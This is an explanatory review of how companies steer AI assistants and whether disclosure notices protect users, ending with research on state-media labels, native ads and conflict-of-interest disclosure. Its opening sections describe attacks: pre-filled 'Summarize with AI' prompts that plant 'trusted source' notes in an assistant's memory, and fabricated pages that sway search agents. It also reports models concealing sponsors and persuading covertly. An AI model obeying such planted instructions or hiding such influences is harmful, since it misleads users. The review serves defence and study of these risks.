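### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence recommendations without paying the operator. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant complies, it saves that instruction in its memory.

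The researchers reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software lets any website add such a button.

This method gets around the ranking described earlier, which gives web pages less authority than users. The company's instruction arrives as part of the user's own message, so the model cannot detect from the text that somebody else wrote it.

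Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often the notes changed a later recommendation. Results varied between assistants, and the researchers could no longer reproduce several earlier cases after companies improved their defences. The number of attempts shows that marketers think the method is worth trying, but a successful test would be stronger evidence that it works.

The assistant could fairly easily record the note's origin when saving it. The software can tell that the message came from a link rather than the user's typing, and the message usually includes the address of the page to be summarised. The saved entry could read: "Trusted source for cloud services: Relecloud. Saved on 3 February from a link that opened this chat." (Relecloud is a fictitious company in Microsoft's example.) The assistant could also ask the user to approve the note before saving it.

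If an assistant has saved a note from a link that favours Relecloud, and the user asks weeks later which cloud provider to choose, the assistant could mention the note and its source, or ignore it. But a record of where notes came from also reveals more about which pages a person visits.

Microsoft advises people to delete saved memories they don't recognise and to ask the assistant to explain suspicious recommendations. Checking the saved memories is more reliable, because a model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer.

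### Product pages written to persuade assistants

A company can also target the pages that an assistant retrieves. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top search results with fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service. On average, the models' final answers recommended it in 13.4% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4% of cases.

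Instructions hidden in a page led the models to endorse a product in only 0.3% of cases. Three pages that seemed to come from independent sources succeeded in 24.8% of cases. The rate reached 37.2% when the pages were an apparent authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both. Adding distinct sources made endorsement more likely, but repeating the same source did not. The models evidently counted one party's pages as several pieces of evidence, the same error as in the earlier example of five websites with one story.

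These rates apply only when the search engine returns the fabricated pages, so they overstate the risk in ordinary use. Greater suspicion can also lead a model to reject legitimate products. In a side test on add-on software for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a legitimate product in eight of ten cases with no planted pages, while two GPT models accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

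The common owner of these pages hides its connection to them, so the assistant has no label to pass on to the user. The assistant can still describe the evidence accurately, for example by saying that three sites praise the product but it could not confirm that they are independent.

### Ads aimed at agents

Assistants increasingly act as agents, calling outside tools to search for products or compare services. Many of these tools connect to assistants through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP connections in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%.

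Such ads are rare but poorly labelled. Of the 6,499 ads collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% had neither that label nor any of the other four elements the researchers looked for, which were the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship and a separation from ordinary results. Almost two-thirds of the links hid their destination, and a standard ad-blocking list recognised only 4.5% of the ads.

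Many of the links were affiliate links, which earn the tool's owner a commission if the user buys something. An affiliate link does not prove that money changed the recommendation, since the tool might have recommended the same product without a commission. But the owner still has a financial interest in the sale, and the user cannot see that interest.

A label may never reach the user. The tool's owner has an incentive not to add one, because earlier experiments cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that agents choose an item less often when it carries the word "Sponsored". If the owner does add a label, the model receives it as ordinary text and can leave it out of the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The 65% non-disclosure rate in Wu's experiment gives some reason for concern, although the system prompt had asked the models to favour sponsors.

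Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid result carry standard fields for the sponsorship, the advertiser, why the result was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The assistant's software would display these beside the product regardless of what the model wrote, much as ChatGPT displays its ad labels. The software could also check the links for affiliate codes that the tool's owner had not declared.

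This would work well for a list of products. It would be harder when the model combines several results into a paragraph of advice, because the software would have to work out which sentences relied on the paid result. If it labelled the whole paragraph instead, readers might overlook the label, as many of Tang's participants did, or see it without knowing which recommendation to doubt.

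## Experiments that warned people about a persuasive or biased AI

About half the people who received a "Sponsored" link in Tang's chatbot study said they had not noticed it. More prominent notices could fix that, but people can read a notice and still be just as easy to influence. In several experiments from 2026, researchers used notices that were hard to overlook. Some cut the AI's influence by about half, while others made no detectable difference.

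In most of these experiments, people state an opinion, talk with an AI that argues for one side, and state their opinion again. The researchers then compare the average change in opinion with and without a notice. A smaller change with the notice means it weakened the AI's influence, but doesn't show that people judged the question any better.

### Labels that say only "AI"

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no information about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed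 this increase by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in conversation. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot for two to six rounds. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw an identity label. The label appeared before the chat and stayed on screen throughout. It followed the logic of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

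The label gave these people little new information, since 98% of those who did not see it knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. This cannot fully explain what Gallegos and colleagues found, because their label did inform many people. Only 31% of their readers who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, and nearly all who saw the label believed it. A better explanation may be that people can judge an argument without trusting its author. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset some distrust.

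Labels on pictures have more effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded something, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it.

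An identity label could even do harm when a chatbot is correcting a false belief, though the evidence is mixed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that their chatbot worked even though people perceived it as an AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that, in this study of 554 people, beliefs in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human.

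Identity labels looked more powerful in some earlier research because it asked people how persuasive a message seemed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports tentative evidence of this from a study of a chatbot that secretly received data on users' heart rates and pupils. After the researchers revealed the sensing, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. The study had only 24 participants, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

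### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the fuller card, which added the chatbot's instructions to the identity label. A highlighted box began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point during the chat.

In this group, support rose by 6.3 points, half as much as without a notice. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. The chatbot's software received no information about which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot could not have adjusted its arguments to the notice.

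Of the people who saw the instructions, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once in their messages, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They also reported looking for flaws in its arguments and thinking of contrary information. They were hardly any angrier and wrote slightly more messages, so the notice did not work by making them give up on the conversation.

The experiment cannot show which part of the notice mattered. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal might have had more effect than learning what the goal was. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which an earlier study had found people easy to persuade, so there might be less persuasion to prevent on other subjects.

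### Warning people about AI in general

When nobody can trace an influence on an AI's answer, a general warning is often the only notice users can get. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

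In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as gun checks or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial opinion, or in a random direction if that opinion was near the middle. Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%.

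This percentage is less certain than its interval suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw no warning changed by an average of 8.4 points. Dividing the two gives a reduction of about a quarter. Neither figure is clearly right, because the two pooled estimates weight the topics differently, and some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time. The warning clearly had an effect, but it may have reduced the change by less than half.

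In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, and the more specific warning by 3.5. A rough calculation from the reported test gives this difference a margin of error of about three points either way. Naming the side could therefore have added almost as much protection as the general warning gave, and the experiment would probably not have detected it.

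The general warning also had an advantage it would lack in everyday use. People read it just before talking to an AI that argued for one side, so they could easily guess that it applied. If the same text appeared under every chat, it would usually accompany answers it had no bearing on, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and people would have less reason to take it seriously when it mattered.

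### Telling people that a chatbot leans against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it favours the other political party. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

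Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw no information about bias. Another quarter read a balanced notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. Half of this last group also saw facts linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the opposing party, with a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

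Without a notice, agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The notice about training data made this drop 23% smaller, and the version with Altman made it 28% smaller. People who saw the stronger version wrote more and argued more. The balanced notice had no detectable effect. Based on DiGiuseppe and Robison's figures, it could have cut persuasion by up to about 17%, but a 50% cut is very unlikely.

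### Two warnings that did not clearly help

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied an AI that suggests words as people write. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty, some with suggestions that favoured one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person typed "In my view" and the AI suggested a complete argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment.

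After writing, people who had received biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards it. Neither warning people before they wrote nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the effect.

A warning also didn't clearly reduce a chatbot's influence in an experiment on shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot that secretly promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Of these people, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% of people who were warned beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough interval runs from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so the warning and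 labels might have helped somewhat.

### Why some notices worked better than others

The table compares the notices by what they told people.

| Experiment | What the notice told people | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | You are talking to an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This AI has instructions to change your opinion, shown here | Cut by half |
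| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade you | Cut by about half in percentage terms |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may have biases | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | This AI's training data lean against your party | Cut by 23% to 28% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | This chatbot promotes some books, labelled here | Small cut, not significant |

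Warnings may work better with chatbots than with autocomplete because a chatbot makes claims that a person can dispute, and people who read an effective warning did dispute them. Autocomplete instead offers to finish the person's own sentence, so the person has no one to argue with. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that suggestions had more influence when they appeared during writing than when the same suggestions were shown as ordinary text, which suggests that people are partly persuaded by what they write themselves. This can't be the only mechanism, since the views of people who rejected every suggestion also shifted. Warnings can also fail in conversation, as they did for the book buyers, who were talking to a chatbot.

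The notices also differed in strength. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made people wait on a page that quoted the chatbot's instructions. Science News compares one of the autocomplete warnings to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, though Naaman describes telling people that the AI was biased. If the Science News comparison is accurate, that warning resembled the balanced notice that had no effect on DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants.

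Timing explains less of why some warnings worked and others didn't. The successful warnings all came before the conversation, when people could still use them to question what they read, and a debriefing comes too late for that. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tried a warning in advance, and it failed too.

The best-supported explanation is that a notice helps when it leads people to see a message as an attempt to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that awareness of the attempt rose by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when people saw the chatbot's instructions, but did not rise when they saw only the identity label. By contrast, about three-quarters of the people who used the biased autocomplete called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. People may not connect an earlier warning with a suggestion that looks balanced.

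People can recognise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people talked with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They rated it far higher on "trying to persuade" than other people rated a chatbot that discussed an unrelated subject. The opposing chatbot still moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to shift support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points.

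People also need a reason to resist persuasion. Salvi and colleagues picked the promoted books at random, so a promoted book was on average as good as any other, and a reader who saw the label and took the recommendation anyway may have lost nothing. Someone with a firm view on immigration has more reason to resist being persuaded by a chatbot.

A warning about mistakes can work when people are able to check the answer, even if it doesn't mention persuasion. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave systematically wrong advice about some of the pictures. When people then continued without the AI, those who had read a general warning about errors and biases showed less of its bias. But even after a warning, people who had the AI's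 help made more errors than people who worked alone. Anyone could check this advice by looking at the cells, but few people can check a claim about the effects of rent control while chatting.

### The cost when the AI is right

The strongest notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made the chatbot less persuasive, but the chatbot was trying to correct beliefs that most economists consider wrong, so the notice left more people mistaken. Among people who strongly held such a belief, 34.4% of those who saw no notice abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who saw this one.

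The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that an AI moves people's opinions by m points on average, and that it moves them away from the truth in a share q of conversations and towards it in the rest. A notice that halves every change prevents m/2 points of harm in the first group and m/2 points of benefit in the second. The average gain is therefore

(m/2) × q − (m/2) × (1 − q) = (m/2) × (2q − 1).

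With m = 12 and q = 0.1, the result is −4.8, so the notice does more harm than good. With q = 0.7, the result rises to 2.4, and the notice helps. If errors in either direction matter equally, a notice that makes people resist everything the AI says helps only when the AI misleads them more than half the time.

This is an argument for attaching strong notices to particular conversations. An assistant told to promote a bank's loans probably misleads people more often than one that wasn't, so a notice limited to that assistant is more likely to help. A warning on every conversation would also reduce the influence of good advice.

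The calculation assumes that people discount true and false claims equally. A better notice would lead them to reject only the false ones, but these political experiments were not designed to measure that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an automated fact-check on their chatbot's claims and classified 95.7% as accurate, so their notice mostly weakened the effect of true statements. The notice could still be justified, because a campaign can mislead by choosing only the facts that favour its policy. But most of the policies have no agreed right answer, so it is unclear whether 12.6 points was too much persuasion or 6.3 too little.

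Vicente and Matute's tissue pictures have correct answers, so the benefit of their warning is clearer. A comparable test of political or commercial notices would give people both sound and misleading arguments and count how many of each they accepted.

### Notices from the assistant itself

In both Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and Orchinik and Rand's, the researchers gave the notice outside the conversation. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of an assistant telling people about the influences on its own answers. This is a large gap, because most proposals for honest assistants depend on the assistant giving the notice.

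An assistant that volunteers its sponsor's interest may seem unusually honest, and people might then trust its recommendation more than they should. Or they might take the disclosure as proof that they can't rely on anything it writes. A notice from a third party avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't make the assistant seem more honest.

An assistant's own disclosure would also differ in content from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, which partly told people that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal. If it was the concealment that put people off, an open admission by the assistant might reduce persuasion less than their experiment suggests. But an assistant could mention an influence exactly where it affects the answer, which a card shown before the conversation cannot do.

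Assistants are unlikely to volunteer what influences their answers if their instructions forbid it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found only one conversation among their 1,500 in which the model disclosed its assigned strategy. In five others, it declined to argue for the policy and offered a neutral comparison.

### What happens with repeated use

The political warnings that worked came before a single conversation in a paid study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people may get used to them. Even under ideal conditions, only 79.1% of the people who had seen the instructions correctly recalled them immediately after the experiment, compared with 97.8% for the simple identity label. A longer notice on the hundredth visit would presumably do worse, though nobody has measured how quickly the protection fades.

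Velez and colleagues provide some evidence about repeated persuasion, though they did not test a notice. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some people's views on a basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over the next eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation.

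The assistant had few chances to persuade. It never mentioned a basic income to four in ten people in the group, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. People who received more mentions were no more persuaded.

This suggests that short experiments exaggerate how much ordinary users need protection from a hidden political instruction. The finding does not easily extend to shopping, where users ask for recommendations and so give the sponsor a chance to influence them. The researchers also told the assistant to be restrained, and participants knew they might see persuasive material.

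Even without a notice, users rated the altered assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the normal one, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that hides political persuasion in an assistant therefore risks losing customers, but these differences are too small for any particular user to tell that something is wrong.

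### Lost trust and false notices

A good warning would lower trust in the persuader without lowering trust in AI generally. Orchinik and Rand's warnings came close. They reduced general trust in AI by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant, and the interval makes a fall of more than 2.4 points unlikely. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan notices did more damage. The stronger one reduced general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and readers' willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. It described a named product as siding with the reader's opponents, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warnings described something that AI can do.

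People who saw the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them. This reaction may be fair to a campaign that instructs its chatbot to hide its goal, but it also gives campaigns a strong reason not to disclose voluntarily, or to write something vague.

People could exploit the same reactions with false notices. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true facts about Altman and real photographs, yet they made the same model look left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats. Both groups became harder to persuade. A politician could get supporters to ignore an accurate correction by calling the assistant biased, without showing that it had made an error.

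A notice can also mislead by sounding harmless. A campaign could describe its chatbot as "an AI that provides information about housing", which might be accurate, without disclosing that the chatbot was instructed to change people's minds. Disclosing that instruction halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

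## Labels on state media, advertising and conflicted advice

Experiments with chatbots are recent and mostly last one session, but other kinds of disclosure have a longer record. YouTube has labelled state-funded news channels since 2018, publishers mark articles that advertisers paid for, and doctors and financial advisers declare their conflicts of interest. In all three cases, many people missed the disclosure or didn't take enough account of it.

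### Funding labels on YouTube

YouTube's notice appears below the video and names the government that funds the channel. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested it in two experiments with 580 and 1,275 Americans. A control group watched an unrelated video. The others watched a clip in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, dismissed reports of Russian interference in American elections. Some saw the clip with no label, some with YouTube's label, and some with the same words inside the video frame for ten seconds before and after the clip.

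In April 2020, YouTube's label on RT videos was a light grey box. Only 36% of the people who saw it knew afterwards that the Russian state funds RT, no more than among people who saw no label. By July, YouTube had made the box blue, and 51% knew, 10 points more than without a label. The version inside the video frame raised this to 64%. Nassetta and Gross attribute the improvement from April to July to the colour, but the two experiments also used different clips and participants.

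The July clip, which accused American media of inventing stories about Russia, lowered trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC by 5% when shown without a label. With YouTube's label, the drop was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). With the label inside the frame, there was no detectable drop. These results are weaker evidence for labels than they appear, because each version of the clip was compared with the control group and not with the other versions. A significant drop and a non-significant one can be nearly the same size. YouTube's label also lowered trust in news on social media and in outlets people didn't know, including sources that had done nothing to deserve suspicion.

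An assistant that labels a link at the foot of its answer uses the placement that worked worst. Naming the owner in the same sentence as the claim ("the Russian state agency TASS reports that...") is closer to the label inside the frame, because anyone who reads the claim will also see the owner's name.

### What happened when Twitter added and removed labels

Twitter began labelling state-affiliated accounts in August 2020, in small grey text under the account's name. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, published in 2025, reports an experiment from May 2022 in which 2,555 Americans rated the accuracy of tweets from state outlets on a scale from 1 to 4. False claims received an average rating of 1.92 without a label and 1.96 with one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.09, so any reduction in belief was probably tiny. The labels also did not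 measurably change trust in the outlets or belief in true tweets. A fact-check label on the same false claims lowered their rating by 0.19.

Most people apparently never noticed the grey text. Between 15% and 31% correctly recalled it, depending on the version, but 11% of those shown no label also remembered one. By comparison, 52% correctly recalled the fact-check label, which was larger and blue. The wording may also have been a problem, since a third of participants had said beforehand that they trusted "state-affiliated media" at least moderately. An exploratory analysis suggested that the label made false claims more believable to people who trusted such outlets. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, which reports two experiments on Facebook's version, found that the label reduced engagement only when people noticed it, and had more effect for countries they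 viewed negatively.

The labels' effects look much larger in data from Twitter itself. *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2023) analysed 49,126 tweets by 30 Chinese outlets and found that people shared them less as soon as the labels appeared. The reduction lasted and was strongest for political content. Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023. Over the next 90 days, likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts rose by 70%, from 2.93 million to 4.98 million, although the number of posts barely changed, according to *X's Unchecked Propaganda* (Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang, 2023).

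Neither result isolates the effect of the label. When Twitter introduced it, the company also stopped recommending the labelled accounts, and it lifted that restriction about three weeks before removing the labels. DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023) dates the change in recommendations to about 29 March, when several accounts that had been losing followers suddenly began to gain them. RT's editor-in-chief thanked Musk, saying "Now you can even find me in a search", which fits the change in recommendations better than the removal of the label. Given how few people noticed the label in the experiment, the recommendations probably account for most of the effect.

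The developer of an assistant could easily repeat this confusion. If it began labeling state outlets and ranking them lower in the same week, and users then relied on those outlets less, nobody could tell which change had helped. The developer would learn more by making one change at a time.

Labels can also change who comments. Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023), in *Look Who's Watching*, coded 8,071 comments on 88 videos that five state-funded channels had posted in the three days before and the three days after YouTube introduced its labels. Likes fell only for RT. Yet comments on RT's videos became 30% less likely to be critical, and 70% less likely to criticise RT as a source. Perhaps critics thought the label made their criticism unnecessary. But the study covered only six days, so the news that week may instead have drawn a different audience.

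Al Jazeera English and Voice of America objected that YouTube's notice equated them with propaganda outlets. An assistant has more room than a fixed notice, so it can explain that a government funds a broadcaster and add what is known about who controls its editors.

### Advertisements that look like articles

A native advertisement imitates the journalism around it, often including the font. Generally fewer than one reader in four can tell such an advertisement from a news article, even though it carries a disclosure. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) varied the wording and position of the disclosure in two experiments. More people recognised the advertisement when the disclosure used the word "advertising" or "sponsored", and when it was in the middle or at the bottom of the page. Position mattered because people were more likely to look at the disclosure in those places.

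Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* notes that most publishers put the disclosure at the top. Its experiment found that explicit wording helped most when it was also visually prominent, and that the sponsor's logo might help a little.

ChatGPT's ads have their own labelled box, so this research matters more for assistants that work sponsored products into their prose. The label should be next to the product, and "sponsored" is a safer word than "partner" or "featured". But operators have little reason to choose the clearer word, because people who recognised the advertising in Wojdynski and Evans's experiments generally thought less of the brand and the publisher. This is a good argument for having someone other than the operator set the wording.

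### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A label does little for readers who miss it, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that a disclosure that was almost impossible to miss left people worse off.

In the experiment, 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators, and the estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who then saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy. In the other two, advisers were paid more the higher the estimator guessed, and estimators in one of those groups saw a bold note disclosing this directly below the suggestion. Advisers also recorded a private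 estimate and earned a bonus for its accuracy.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

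Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, although their private estimates hardly changed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

Estimators discounted the suggestions more when they saw the note, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. The gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02, when it needed to grow by $4.00. The increase was not statistically significant. To correct for a bias, people have to know how large it is, and the note gave only its direction. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* quotes an example from the paper in which a doctor prescribes a drug and mentions that its manufacturer sponsors the doctor's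 research, which leaves the patient aware of a conflict but still not knowing whether to take the drug.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the estimators who got the disclosure were almost exactly right as a group. People tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice happened to push the average back towards the truth. But individual guesses were more scattered, and the typical error was 30% larger than without disclosure. The loss in pay was only borderline significant (p = 0.052), so the evidence that advisers exaggerated more is stronger than the evidence that estimators earned less.

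How much of this applies to an AI assistant depends on whether we treat the model or the company deploying it as the adviser. A language model may feel no guilt that disclosure could relieve. But a travel site that sees bookings fall after it adds a "Sponsored" label can rewrite its system prompt to push the sponsor harder, and software that tunes prompts for sales might do the same without anyone intending it. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could not react to the notices this way, so notices might protect users less in a market where companies can adjust.

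Cain and Loewenstein have described another effect, the "burden of disclosure", in which patients who learn of a doctor's conflict of interest trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would hint that they think the doctor is corrupt. This effect may be milder with AI assistants, since presumably few people worry about insulting a chatbot.

### When disclosing a conflict helps

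Later experiments differ on how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm in some experiments. They are sceptical of the most favourable results, because disclosure tends to work best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, while real advisers are often biased without meaning to be. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice is arguably one of those favourable cases, because it revealed an order to conceal the chatbot's goal. A milder notice, such as "this assistant's operator has commercial partners", leaves the user in the same position as the doctor's patient.

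*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports that people were better able to discount biased advice when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. The comparison shows the size of the bias, which the note about the coin jars did not. For an assistant, this means showing the sponsored flight next to the one it would have recommended without a sponsor. A user who sees a $420 sponsored flight beside a $210 alternative doesn't have to work out how much the sponsorship distorted the advice.

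Competition among advisers may achieve more than a disclosure rule. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But reputation keeps advisers honest only if clients eventually find out that the advice was bad. Students in the experiment learned what was in the jar, while someone who follows an assistant's hotel recommendation rarely learns how good the other hotels were.

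Economists have argued that disclosure needs no rule if buyers assume the worst of silent sellers. The sellers with the best products will reveal their quality, the next best will follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst are silent. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this and found that people were too trusting of silence, so senders often kept quiet. Behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure when people learned after each round what the silent senders had been hiding. Assistants offer no such feedback, so an operator that discloses nothing can expect users to assume that there is nothing to disclose.

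### How labelling some items changes the rest

Labels can make this misplaced trust worse. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that warnings on some false headlines make the unlabelled ones more credible, because people wonder whether a missing warning means somebody checked the story and found it true.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants who saw no warnings rated 22.0% of false headlines as accurate. Among those who saw warnings, the figure was 18.7% for false headlines with a warning and 22.9% for false headlines without one.

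The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

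People were sensible to find headlines without a stamp more credible. In the "FALSE"-only group, each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones had stamps. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so not having a stamp raised the chance that a headline was true from 50% to 80%. The same inference made the four unstamped false headlines seem more credible too.

Whether warnings do more good than harm therefore depends on how many false items get one. If a share t of false headlines carries a stamp, the second experiment's figures put the break-even point where

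t × 13.7 = (1 − t) × 6.4, which gives t ≈ 0.32.

If fewer than about a third were labelled, people would share more falsehoods than if there were no labels. The smaller effects in the first experiment put that threshold at about a fifth. The calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size however few labels there are. The effect would probably shrink if people knew that most items hadn't been checked, and participants in the second experiment had read that fact-checkers had covered 75% of the headlines.

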